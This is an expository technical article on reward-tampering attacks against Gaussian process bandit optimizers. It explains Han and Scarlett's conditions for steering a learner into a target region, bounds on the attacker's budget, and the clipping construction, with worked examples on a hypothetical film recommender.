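# Steering a Black-Box Optimizer into a Target Region by Tampering with Its Rewards

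## Searching for the best input when rewards can be altered

Bayesian optimization searches for the input that maximizes an unknown function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. An algorithm called the learner tries an input, observes a noisy score, updates a statistical model of the function, and uses the model to choose the next input. Engineers use this method to tune machine-learning models, robots and recommender systems. Theorists study the same task as a *bandit* problem, a term that comes from a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best by playing them.

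Because the method relies on the scores, someone who can alter them before the learner reads them can mislead the search, and may even make the learner settle in a region the attacker chose while better inputs lie elsewhere. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, set up this problem for functions on a continuous domain and looked for learners that withstand the tampering. Han and Scarlett (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, studied when an attacker can steer the learner and how much tampering that takes.

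### The query loop and regret

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts by a score that uses weights and rules to combine several predictions, such as the chance that a user will click on a post or comment on it. Nobody can calculate in advance which weights work best. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes how engineers at the company gave one setting of the weights to a group of users, measured what those users did, and let a model propose further settings. A single test can need millions of samples, so the number of queries stays small. One experiment with nine parameters fitted the model to 64 tested settings.

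A smaller, hypothetical service recommends films and tunes two weights, one for a film's newness and one for its popularity. Each week t, the learner picks a setting x_t, the service runs it, and the learner receives the week's average star rating as the reading y_t. The objective f gives the true average rating for every setting, and the true optimum x* is the setting that maximizes f. Without tampering, y_t = f(x_t) + z_t, where z_t is random noise with mean zero and variance σ².

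The usual yardstick for a learner is its regret over the horizon of T queries:

R_T = [f(x*) − f(x_1)] + … + [f(x*) − f(x_T)]

If the best setting would earn 4.2 stars and the learner tries one worth 3.9, that week adds 0.3 to the regret. The learner cannot compute its own regret, because f(x*) is unknown. The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with T. If it grows linearly, the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round tends to zero, and the value of the best input tried so far must also approach the optimum, since the best query cannot be worse than the average.

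### Predictions from a Gaussian process

The two weights have infinitely many settings, so the learner has to predict f at settings it has never tried. It can do this with a Gaussian process (GP), which treats the values of f at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal random variables. A function k(x, x'), called the kernel, sets the covariance between the values at x and x'. Common kernels give nearby inputs a high covariance and distant inputs a low one, so a good reading at one setting raises the prediction for similar settings.

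Write y for the column of readings taken before round t, K_t for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of queried inputs, k_t(x) for the column of kernel values between x and each queried input, and λ for the noise variance that the model assumes. With I as the identity matrix, the prediction μ_t(x) and the uncertainty σ_t(x) follow from two formulas:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

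For example, suppose that k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, that λ = 0.25, and that the learner has one reading y_1, taken at x_1. At an input x with k(x, x_1) = 0.8, the prediction is 0.8 · y_1 / 1.25 = 0.64 · y_1, and the uncertainty has dropped from 1 to about 0.70. If an attacker lowers the reading by one unit, the prediction at x drops by 0.64, although nobody has tested x, and the uncertainty stays at about 0.70. The readings enter only the first formula, which gives the prediction, as Letham and Bakshy point out for other reasons. For a given kernel and given queries, false readings therefore leave the learner exactly as confident as true ones would. As Bogunovic and colleagues note, correlation between inputs lets the learner generalize from few readings, but it also lets one corrupted reading damage the predictions for many nearby inputs.

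Most of the theory concerns two kernels. With r for the distance between x and x' and l for a length-scale, the squared exponential kernel is exp(−r² / (2l²)), and it describes very smooth functions. The Matérn kernel has a further parameter ν that controls smoothness:

k(x, x') = (2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)) · (√(2ν) · r/l)^ν · J_ν(√(2ν) · r/l)

Here Γ is the gamma function and J_ν is a modified Bessel function. For ν = 5/2, the value used in Han and Scarlett's main experiments, the formula reduces to (1 + √5 · r/l + 5r²/(3l²)) · exp(−√5 · r/l). A small ν allows rough functions, and the kernel approaches the squared exponential as ν grows.

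A kernel also provides a measure of how rough a particular function is. The functions that can be built by adding multiples of the kernel centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). For a finite sum f(x) = Σ a_i k(x_i, x), the RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the square root of Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j), taken over all pairs i, j. The norm limits how high the function can rise and how fast it can change. If k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, then |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖, and |f(x) − f(x')| is at most ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x')). Narrow features make the norm large. A smooth bump of height ε and radius w has a Matérn norm of order ε/w^ν, so with ν = 5/2, halving the width at the same height multiplies this estimate by almost six.

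The learner assumes that f is a fixed, unknown function whose RKHS norm ‖f‖ is at most some number B. This differs from assuming that f is a random draw from the GP, because such a draw has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, as noted in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009).

### GP-UCB and its guarantee

A learner that always queries the input with the highest prediction tends to get stuck on a local peak. One that always queries the most uncertain input wastes effort in regions where the prediction is plainly low. The algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds the two quantities and queries the input with the largest sum:

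x_t maximizes μ_t(x) + √β_t · σ_t(x)

The number β_t sets the width of the confidence band around the prediction. Theorists often take

√β_t = B + (σ/√λ) · √(2(γ + ln(1/δ)))

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ is the information gain, defined below, for the readings so far. If nobody tampers with the readings, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true value f(x) lies within √β_t · σ_t(x) of the prediction, at every input and in every round. In practice people often run narrower bands. Srinivas and colleagues themselves found that the algorithm did better in their tests when they divided β_t by five.

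The band bounds the regret in each round, f(x*) − f(x_t). The learner chooses the input x_t with the highest upper edge, so that edge is at least as high as the upper edge at x*, which is at least f(x*). The true value f(x_t) is at least the lower edge at x_t. The regret is therefore at most the full width of the band at x_t, which is 2√β_t · σ_t(x_t). The learner can have large regret in a round only if it queries an input where it is still very uncertain, and each such query reduces that uncertainty.

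How long can this go on? The answer depends on how much there is to learn. The maximum information gain γ_T is the most that T readings can reveal about f:

γ_T = the maximum, over all choices of x_1, …, x_T, of ½ ln det(I + K/λ)

with K the kernel matrix of those T inputs. For the inputs that the learner actually queries, the same expression equals half the sum of ln(1 + σ_t(x_t)²/λ) over the rounds. So γ_T caps the total uncertainty that the learner can meet at its own queries. Adding up the bounds for the single rounds gives a regret of order √(β_T γ_T T), and because β_T itself grows with γ_T, the worst case is of order γ_T √T.

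Smoother kernels leave less to learn, so γ_T grows more slowly. In d dimensions it grows like (ln T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel. For the Matérn kernel, Srinivas and colleagues first proved a rate of T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))), up to logarithmic factors, and later work lowered it to T^(d/(2ν+d)), the rate given in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025). For two weights and ν = 5/2, the exponent falls from about 0.55 to about 0.29. Multiplied by √T, the older rate exceeds T and so gives no useful regret bound, while the newer one bounds the regret of GP-UCB at roughly T^0.79. Other learners reach √(γ_T T), here about T^0.64, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. If f is a random draw from the GP and the kernel is smooth enough, GP-UCB itself achieves regret of about √T, according to *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian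 Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025). That result does not apply under the RKHS assumption, which the work on tampering mostly uses.

All these guarantees assume that the noise averages out to zero. Tampering violates this assumption and shifts the centre of the band without widening it, so the band may no longer contain the true function.

### Altered readings and the attacker's budget

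In the corrupted setting the attacker adds an amount c_t to the reading of round t, and the absolute amounts may sum to at most a budget C:

y_t = f(x_t) + c_t + z_t, with |c_1| + … + |c_T| ≤ C

Suppose 10,000 accounts rate films on the invented service each week and the attacker controls 100 of them. Switching those 100 ratings from five stars to one lowers the average by 0.04, so c_t = −0.04, and doing this for fifty weeks uses 2 units of budget. Fake ratings can be bought: *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) lists bots, click farms and fake reviews as sources of corrupted feedback in ranking systems, and *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who offer free products or commissions in exchange for five-star reviews.

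Without a limit on tampering, the problem would be trivial because an attacker could replace every reading with an arbitrary number. Attacks are interesting when their budget is small relative to the number of rounds. In an illustration by Bogunovic and colleagues, a budget of 3.5 is enough to make GP-UCB abandon the true optimum within 50 rounds.

The budget limits the summed size of the alterations but not their number. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, object that a single reading from a broken sensor can use up any such budget. They propose limiting the number of altered readings instead and allowing each alteration to be infinitely large. This seems the more natural model for accidents, but the summed size is closer to the actual cost for an attacker who pays for each fake rating.

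Regret is still defined by the true f, because fake ratings do not change how good the recommended films are for the genuine users, whose experience the service is meant to improve. Regret could also be defined by the corrupted values, but the two versions differ by at most 2C, which is negligible when C is small compared with T.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows f and can calculate how much to lower the reward of each rival setting. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know f and has to guess a reduction large enough to be safe. Assuming that an attacker knows f is a strong assumption when even the film service under attack does not. White-box attacks are mainly useful for showing how little tampering could suffice.

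At least against learners that choose at random, it also matters whether the attacker sets the corruption before or after the learner draws an input. In the model of Bogunovic and colleagues, the attacker knows f, the past rounds and the probability that the learner will pick each input, but must fix a corruption for every input before the draw. The largest of these corruptions counts against the budget, whether or not the learner draws that input. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, call this attacker weak. Their strong, or action-observing, attacker sees the chosen input and its uncorrupted reading before deciding on a corruption. Suppose the learner draws a particular input in one round out of a hundred, and the attacker wants every reading of it to be one unit lower. Over 1,000 rounds, the weak attacker uses 1,000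 units of budget and the strong attacker about 10.

Against GP-UCB, it makes no difference whether the attacker can see the current query. The algorithm is deterministic, so anyone who knows its rule and past readings can work out the next query, and Han and Scarlett let their attacker see x_t throughout. It does matter against robust learners, some of which randomize for protection. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) observes that work on defences typically assumes an attacker who cannot see the learner's action, which is a weaker attacker than the one assumed in work on attacks. Di and Gu list several exceptions for linear bandits, where the reward is a linear function of the input. A published defence and a published attack may still assume different attackers, so one has to check before comparing them.

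### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An attacker may simply want the learner to do badly. The aim of an untargeted attack is to make regret as large as possible, typically linear in T, and it does not matter where the learner ends up as long as it stays away from good inputs. A targeted attack names a place. The attacker picks a target region R_target and tries to maximize

N_T = the number of rounds t ≤ T in which x_t lies in R_target

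Distributors of new releases, for example, might want the film service to settle on settings that weight newness heavily. For bandits with a finite list of actions, the target is a single action, and Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker with a small budget can steer standard algorithms to it. On a continuous domain, the natural equivalent is a target region. Han and Scarlett steer the learner into this region by altering the rewards to match a false objective whose highest values lie inside it.

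A targeted attack on a poor region is also a successful untargeted one. Let x̃* be the target peak, the best input in R_target under the true objective. Every query inside the region then loses at least f(x*) − f(x̃*), and therefore

R_T ≥ [f(x*) − f(x̃*)] · N_T

If the gap is a positive constant and the learner spends a fixed share of its rounds in the region, regret grows linearly. Suppose the region contains settings with a heavy weight on newness, which earn at most 3.9 stars, while the best setting earns 4.2. A learner that spends 90 of 100 weeks in the region loses at least 27 stars in total. The inequality gives a bound of zero when the region contains x*, and a small bound when the target peak is nearly as good as the optimum. In such cases the attacker can succeed fully while adding little regret. Security research on recommender systems similarly distinguishes targeted attacks,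 which promote chosen items, from attacks that degrade the whole service. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as typically stealthier and more harmful in practice.

Reward tampering differs from attacks on the learner's inputs, which *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) studies. In that setting, the adversary moves the chosen input by a limited distance, and the learner knows the new point and receives an ordinary noisy reading of f there. The data are uncorrupted, and the difficulty is finding inputs whose neighbours are also good enough.

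Work on poisoned datasets also describes attacks as steering, but there the data are complete before the attack begins. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, delete or duplicate observations to pull a statistician's posterior distribution towards one the attacker has specified. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, do the same for a few chosen quantities or for the decision that depends on them. Unlike the statistician, a bandit learner chooses its next observation, so a false reading in an early round also changes which readings it collects later.

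## When a false objective is enough to steer the learner

The steering attack leaves the learner's noisy readings unchanged inside the target region and may lower them elsewhere. The readings then come from a false objective f̃ whose highest values lie in the region. An algorithm that reliably finds the best input of f will find the best input of f̃ just as reliably, so the learner's ordinary search leads it into the region. Once it stays there, the attacker makes no further changes.

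Suppose again that film settings with a heavy weight on newness earn at most 3.9 stars and that the best setting earns 4.2. An attacker who makes every other setting look worth at most 3.6 stars must lower the rating by up to 0.6 stars in a week when the service tries one of them, and can leave the rating alone in the remaining weeks. The total amount of tampering therefore depends on how often the learner tries settings that look clearly inferior. Theorists have proved limits on this number for standard learners, and Han and Scarlett use those limits to bound the attacker's budget.

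### The conditions and the proof

Call an input Δ-optimal for f̃ if its value is within Δ of the maximum of f̃, and Δ-suboptimal otherwise. In each round the attacker sets c_t = f̃(x_t) − f(x_t), for as long as the budget lasts. Theorem 1 of Han and Scarlett assumes that for some Δ > 0 and B_0 > 0:

(i) every Δ-optimal input of f̃ lies in R_target, and f̃ equals f there;

(ii) f and f̃ differ by at most B_0 at every input;

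(iii) the RKHS norm of f̃ is at most B, the limit that the learner assumes.

The theorem also requires that, without tampering and for any objective of norm at most B, the learner makes at most N_0 queries that are Δ-suboptimal in T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. N_0 may depend on T, Δ and δ. Under attack, with the same probability, all but at most N_0 queries land in the target region, and the total tampering is at most B_0 · N_0. If N_0 grows more slowly than T, the region receives T(1 − o(1)) queries, where o(1) is a share that shrinks to zero as T grows.

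The proof takes only a few lines. With this choice of c_t, the reading is

y_t = f(x_t) + c_t + z_t = f̃(x_t) + z_t

which is exactly what the learner would receive if f̃ were the true objective and nobody tampered. Because f̃ has norm at most B, the learner's guarantee covers it, so at most N_0 queries are Δ-suboptimal for f̃. Every other query is Δ-optimal, lies in the region and costs nothing. Each of the exceptions costs at most B_0, so a budget of B_0 · N_0 never runs out.

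The learner can't detect the attack from the readings alone, because an untampered service with objective f̃ would produce the same ones. The learner's confidence band contains f̃ with high probability, though it may not contain f. The attacker needs to know only the difference between f and f̃ at the queried input, so the theorem covers a black-box attack that subtracts a preset amount outside the target region, provided the resulting f̃ meets the theorem's conditions.

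Condition (ii) is a mild restriction because f and f̃ both have norm at most B, so they never differ by more than 2B under the squared exponential and Matérn kernels. Stating B_0 separately just gives a sharper bound when the attacker makes smaller changes.

### Counting the queries to bad inputs

A regret bound already gives a crude N_0. Each Δ-suboptimal query adds more than Δ to the regret, so there can be at most R_T/Δ of them. This is consistent with the remark in Han and Scarlett's conference slides that the theory applies to any algorithm with sublinear regret. For GP-UCB with two weights and ν = 5/2, the regret bound of roughly T^0.79 limits the number of Δ-suboptimal queries to about T^0.79/Δ.

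A direct count gives a much smaller number. It comes from Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, who had a different purpose. Someone tuning a system may not care about the difference between a very good input and the best one, so they studied "lenient" regret, which charges nothing for queries within Δ of the optimum. Its simplest version just counts the remaining queries. For GP-UCB, with the theoretical β_t, this count is at most

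N_max(Δ, T) = the largest N with N ≤ C_1 γ_N β_T / Δ², where C_1 = 8λ⁻¹ / ln(1 + λ⁻¹)

To see why, let f be whichever function generates the readings, and suppose GP-UCB has made N bad queries. Over the first N queries of any search, the squared uncertainties sum to at most C_1γ_N/4. The same limit holds for the N bad queries alone, because the learner's other readings can only reduce uncertainty. The smallest of these squared uncertainties is at most their average, so in at least one bad round τ, the squared uncertainty at x_τ was at most C_1γ_N/(4N). If the confidence band was valid, the regret in that round was at most the band's full width, which was at most √(C_1 β_T γ_N / N). A bad query has a regret of more than Δ, so Δ is less than √(C_1 β_T γ_N / N), and rearranging gives the bound on N.

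The constant C_1 is too small when λ exceeds 1. At the first query, the squared uncertainty is 1, but C_1γ_1/4 is only 1/λ. The corresponding step in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* amounts to using 8/ln(1 + λ⁻¹) instead, which is valid for every λ and equals C_1 at λ = 1.

Cai and colleagues also analyse an elimination algorithm. It keeps a set of inputs that might still be the best, permanently drops an input once its upper edge falls below the highest lower edge anywhere, and always queries the most uncertain input that is left. After N rounds, every remaining input has a squared uncertainty of at most C_1γ_N/(4N). A bad input can survive only while the bands around it and around x* are wide enough to overlap, and this limits the number of bad queries to

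N'_max(Δ) = the largest N with N ≤ 4 C_1 γ_N β_N / Δ²

The horizon T no longer appears. GP-UCB widens its band without limit over the rounds, so it occasionally returns to inputs that look poor, whereas elimination never does. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues on a two-dimensional function, the lenient regret of elimination stopped growing by round 700, while that of GP-UCB kept rising slowly.

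Substituting these counts into the theorem gives Corollary 1 of Han and Scarlett, which states that a budget of B_0 · N_max(Δ, T) is enough to steer GP-UCB and B_0 · N'_max(Δ) is enough for elimination. Under a Matérn kernel with d < 2ν, N_max is of order T^(d/(2ν)) / Δ^(2+d/ν), up to logarithmic factors. For two weights and ν = 5/2 this is T^0.4 / Δ^2.8, so the budget shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the horizon as T grows, but halving the margin multiplies the bound by about seven. In the same case, solving the inequality for elimination gives a count of order 1/Δ^4.7, regardless of the horizon. With the squared exponential kernel, the count for GP-UCB grows only as a power of ln T.

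These rates rely on a bound for the information gain of the Matérn kernel. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, mention a problem with this bound and use a weaker one instead. The weaker bound has the same power of T and differs only in logarithmic factors, so the exponents above do not change.

### Better learners are cheaper to steer

The budget in the theorem is proportional to N_0, the number of mistakes the learner might make when its rewards are not tampered with. A stronger guarantee for the learner therefore lowers the budget that suffices for the attacker. The clearest case is a learner that uses elimination. If the false objective leads it to discard the true optimum, it never looks there again, and the attacker's total tampering stops growing. Han and Scarlett give another example, a batched elimination algorithm by Li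 and Scarlett, against which the sufficient budget would be sublinear in T for every ν > 1/2, in any dimension.

A smoother kernel also helps the attacker, because it has a smaller γ_T. When Han and Scarlett repeated their attacks on two test functions with different kernels, the learner was easiest to steer with the squared exponential kernel and hardest with the Matérn kernel at ν = 3/2. A rougher kernel makes the learner explore more, which keeps it out of the target region for longer.

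The theorem supports only a limited comparison between algorithms, however, because it gives an amount of tampering that is sufficient but may not be necessary. In practice, a weaker learner might take no more tampering to steer than a strong one. Han and Scarlett attacked an elimination algorithm in three experiments and found that it behaved broadly like GP-UCB.

There is also a limit to how far better learners can push the bound down. Cai and colleagues proved that for any learner there is some objective of norm at most B on which, with probability at least δ, the number of bad queries is at least of order

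(σ²/Δ²) · (B/Δ)^(d/ν) · ln(1/δ)

under a Matérn kernel, provided that T is larger than this and Δ is small compared with B. With two weights and ν = 5/2, no choice of learner can therefore bring N_0 below the order of 1/Δ^2.8. This limits what Theorem 1 can promise, but it is not a lower bound on the budget, because a cleverer attack might need less than the theorem does.

Thompson sampling, another standard learner, draws a random function from the GP fitted to the readings and queries that function's maximizer. Takeno and Iwazaki bounded its expected number of Δ-suboptimal queries, and their bound grows with T at the same rate as the known bounds for GP-UCB. Their result does not apply directly to Theorem 1 because it averages over objectives drawn at random from the GP, whereas the theorem needs a guarantee for the particular f̃ that the attacker designs. The learner's randomization also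 makes the attacker's timing important. A weak attacker, who fixes the corruptions in advance, would corrupt rewards even in rounds when the learner queries inside the region, so the total corruption would grow linearly with T.

### The bound at short horizons

To see how much Corollary 1 guarantees for a search of realistic length, take λ = 1, so that C_1 is about 11.5, and let B = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. All values of the objective then lie between −1 and 1. Let the margin be Δ = 0.5, a quarter of the largest possible range.

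The bound also requires γ_N, which depends on the kernel and the domain. *Improved Regret Bounds* shows that a learner gains ½ ln(1 + N/λ) of information by querying a single input N times, so γ_N is at least that large. With γ_N at this minimum, its most favourable value, and a horizon of T = 100, β_T is about 1.7 and N_max is 209. All 100 queries could therefore be bad without violating the corollary, so it gives the attacker no guarantee. At T = 1,000, with γ_N again at its minimum, N_max is 224, so at least 776 queries must land in the region.

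The information gain γ_N is larger in real problems. If the domain can hold ten inputs far enough apart that the kernel between any two is practically zero, γ_N is at least about 5 ln(1 + N/10). The limit on bad queries then rises to roughly 4,070 at T = 1,000, which is again useless because it exceeds the total number of queries. At T = 10,000 the limit is about 4,950, nearly half of all queries.

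Actual attacks need far less tampering than this. Han and Scarlett ran their tests for 100 or 250 queries, and on most functions they found a successful attack whose total tampering was of the order of the objective's range or less. The corollary does not strictly cover those tests, since they used a rule of thumb for β_t that was narrower than the theoretical formula. But the proof is also quite loose at several points. It bounds the information in the bad queries by the most that any N queries could yield, though the learner may have placed them close together. It also counts the full B_0 of tampering for each bad query, though many inputs outside the region are already poor and need little or no lowering. Corollary 1 is useful mainly for describing growth over long horizons, where the necessary tampering per round tends to zero. It is of little use for estimating how much tampering an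 attack needs on a search with a few hundred queries.

### Which conditions an attack really needs

Theorem 1 gives sufficient conditions, and Han and Scarlett concede that an attack can succeed without some of them. For example, the two functions may differ by more than B_0 at a remote, poor input that the learner never queries, so the attacker never has to alter a reward there.

Condition (iii) is not strictly necessary either, since clipping violates it and still works in tests. The condition rules out a sudden drop in f̃ at the edge of the region. For example, with B = 1 and the Matérn kernel at ν = 5/2, f̃ can drop by 0.5 only over a distance of at least 0.4 length-scales. If it falls faster, its norm exceeds the limit and the learner's guarantee no longer applies. The learner may still behave as the attacker wishes, but nobody has proved that it must.

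The norm limit also restricts how the attacker can change a given f. By the triangle inequality, ‖f̃‖ is at most ‖f‖ + ‖f̃ − f‖. If f has norm B/2, any change of norm up to B/2 keeps ‖f̃‖ within the limit B, and an attacker can build such changes from smooth bumps. If f already has norm B, the attacker may be unable to add such a bump without exceeding the limit. But a large norm often comes with many local peaks that an attacker can exploit, so rough objectives are not necessarily safer. Han and Scarlett expect no direct relation between B and the difficulty of an attack.

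They consider condition (i) the closest to necessary. If the attacker has to falsify readings at the maximum of f̃, the learner settles on inputs where the attacker must falsify readings in every round, and the attacker's budget eventually runs out. The learner may still not recover within a finite horizon, because by then it may have collected so many false readings that recovery takes a long time.

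### An objective that keeps rising beyond the region

If the target region is on the side of a hill and the summit is outside it, f keeps rising as one moves uphill through the region and across its edge. Han and Scarlett present this as a difficult case and say they see no apparent way to construct a suitable f̃. A short argument shows that no suitable f̃ exists.

Functions with a finite norm under these kernels are continuous. Let M be the maximum of f̃, and follow any path from an input where f̃ equals M to an input outside the region. By condition (i), f̃ is below M − Δ at the end of the path, so it must reach M − Δ for the first time somewhere along the way. Every input up to and including that point is Δ-optimal for f̃, so by condition (i) it lies in the region and f̃ equals f there. So f itself must fall by Δ on every such path before the path leaves the region. If f slopes upward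 all the way to the region's edge, it doesn't fall along an uphill path out of the region, so no continuous f̃ can meet the conditions for any Δ > 0.

The same argument limits the margin when the region does contain a peak. Suppose ratings fall steadily from 3.9 stars at the target peak to between 3.5 and 3.7 along the edge of the region. A path can then leave the region without dropping below 3.7, so Δ cannot exceed 0.2, however far the attacker lowers the ratings outside. A larger margin requires a sharp drop at the edge. The guaranteed budget grows like 1/Δ^2.8 in this setting, so a shallow peak makes it large. A peak on the boundary of the whole domain is fine, because the learner cannot move past it.

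Attacks on a rising objective can still work. Han and Scarlett tried them on the Bohachevsky function, which has a single maximum and slopes away from it on all sides. They placed the target region on the slope and succeeded, but needed larger budgets than in the easier cases. The most efficient attack lowered all readings outside the region by the same amount, creating a cliff at the region's edge. The learner's smooth model presumably blurs this cliff, so the learner keeps trying inputs just beyond it, and the attacker uses more of its budget each time.

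### Exact conditions in linear bandits

Han and Scarlett remark that necessary conditions seem to be missing even for linear bandits. At about the same time, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. In their setting there are finitely many inputs, called arms, and each arm is a known vector x with expected reward xᵀθ* for an unknown parameter θ*. The attacker sees the chosen arm and wants the learner to pull one target arm x̃ in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a budget that grows more slowly than T. Their test looks for a false parameter θ̃ that makes ε as large as possible, subject to

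x̃ᵀθ̃ = x̃ᵀθ*, x̃ᵀθ̃ ≥ ε + xᵀθ̃ for every other arm x, and ‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1

If the best ε is positive, the attacker can steer every learner with sublinear regret. If it is zero or negative, at least one standard learner, LinUCB, resists every attack with such a budget. The target must keep its true reward and beat all rivals by a margin, and the false model must stay within a norm limit. These requirements closely resemble conditions (i) and (iii).

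A small example shows how steering can fail. Let the arms be (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with θ* = (1, 1) and the first arm as the target. The true rewards are 1, 3 and 1. (Rescaling the vectors to respect the norm limit does not change the result.) If LinUCB pulls the target almost always and the attacker's budget is small relative to T, the many untampered rewards push the target's estimated reward towards 1. The estimated parameter must then be close to (α, 1) for some α, which puts the other two arms at 2 + α and 2 − α. At least one of them has an estimated reward of 2 or more, so LinUCB would switch to it. Without the third arm, the attack works because the attacker can use θ̃ = (−2, 1), which leaves the target at 1 and lowers the other arm to 0. Wang and colleagues show that the attacker can always succeed when the arms are unrelated, so that lowering one reward does not affect the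 estimates for the others.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, in which an action affects the next situation as well as the reward. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy. The test again requires that the rewards along that policy stay unchanged while the policy gains a positive margin over its rivals, under a norm limit. Where this is impossible, any successful attack needs a budget that grows linearly with the horizon, even against a standard learner with no defences. When the margin is exactly zero, the paper's argument covers only attacks of the form the test considers.

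Neither result answers the question for Gaussian processes with a Matérn kernel. In the three-arm example, no parameter of the linear model can make both rivals look bad. A Matérn kernel can fit any values at any finite set of distinct inputs, but with a larger norm, so the obstacle is the norm limit rather than a contradiction. That may be why clipping can violate the limit and still steer the learner for a few hundred rounds, whereas the impossibility results for linear models apply as T grows without bound.

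## The clipping construction

Theorem 1 tells an attacker what a false objective must satisfy, but not how to build one. One way is to subtract a smooth bump from every rival peak. The attacker then has to place and size each bump, which is difficult when f has many dimensions and nobody can plot it. Han and Scarlett therefore propose a simpler attack called clipping, which lowers all high values outside the target region to the same level:

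f̃(x) = f(x) if x is inside R_target

f̃(x) = min{f(x), f(x̃*) − Δ} if x is outside R_target

Here x̃* is the target peak, Δ > 0 is a margin that the attacker chooses, and the cap is f(x̃*) − Δ. The function f̃ is constant over the outside inputs whose true values exceed the cap, and these inputs form the flat top. All other inputs keep their true values. The maximum of f̃ is therefore f(x̃*), and f̃ is at least Δ lower at every outside input.

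The clipping rule predates its use on Gaussian processes. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an "oracle attack" on a finite list of arms, which is clipping with a single arm as the target region. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i with mean reward μ_i, the attacker subtracts max{μ_i − μ_K + ε, 0} from the reward, where μ_K is the mean reward of the target arm and ε is a small margin. The experiments in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) apply the same rule to linear bandits, with a margin of 0.01. Clipped rewards are generally no longer a linear function of the arm, so the attack violates the learner's model there too.

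### One attacked round

Each round of a clipping attack has four steps:

1. The learner updates its predictions from the past readings and picks x_t.
2. The attacker checks whether x_t lies in the target region. If it does, c_t = 0.
3. If x_t lies outside, the attacker compares f(x_t) with the cap. At or below the cap, c_t = 0 again. Above it, the attacker subtracts only the excess, so c_t = −[f(x_t) − f(x̃*) + Δ].
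4. The learner receives y_t = f(x_t) + c_t + z_t, which equals f̃(x_t) + z_t.

The attacker leaves the noise z_t unchanged, so individual readings can still exceed the cap. If the cap is 0.5, the true value is 0.75 and the noise is +0.03, the untampered reading would be 0.78. The attacker subtracts 0.25, so the learner receives 0.53.

Capping the readings themselves at 0.5 would be a different attack. It would remove upward noise and keep downward noise. At an input whose true value equals the cap, normally distributed readings would then average about 0.4σ below the cap, and none would exceed it.

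### A worked example

Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1 and let the target region be [0, 0.4]. The true objective has a low hill inside the region and a high one outside:

f(x) = max(0, 0.6 − 3|x − 0.2|) for x in [0, 0.4]

f(x) = max(0, 1 − 5|x − 0.8|) for x in (0.4, 1]

The target peak is at x̃* = 0.2, with a value of 0.6, and the true optimum is at x* = 0.8, with a value of 1. With Δ = 0.1, the cap is 0.5 and the flat top is the interval (0.7, 0.9). Raising Δ to 0.3 lowers the cap to 0.3 and widens the flat top to (0.66, 0.94).

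| Input x | True value | False value, Δ = 0.1 | Cost, Δ = 0.1 | False value, Δ = 0.3 | Cost, Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Suppose the learner makes 10,000 queries, with 40 spread evenly over the flat top and the rest in the target region. With Δ = 0.1, the average excess on the flat top is 0.25, so the attacker uses about 10 units of budget, or 0.001 per round. The learner's regret is at least 0.4 in each of the other 9,960 rounds, for a total of at least 3,984. With Δ = 0.3, the average excess is 0.35, and 40 queries spread evenly over the wider flat top use about 14 units. The number 40 is an assumption, and the actual number depends on the learner, the noise and the margin.

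Raising the target peak instead would require far more tampering. To make 0.2 look better than 0.8 by a margin of 0.1, the attacker would have to add 0.5 to the reading at 0.2 every time the learner queried it. The learner would then query 0.2 in nearly every round, so the additions would total about 5,000. Jun and colleagues make the same point about arms. If an attacker raises the target arm's rewards, the total change grows in proportion to the horizon, because the learner keeps pulling that arm when the attack succeeds.

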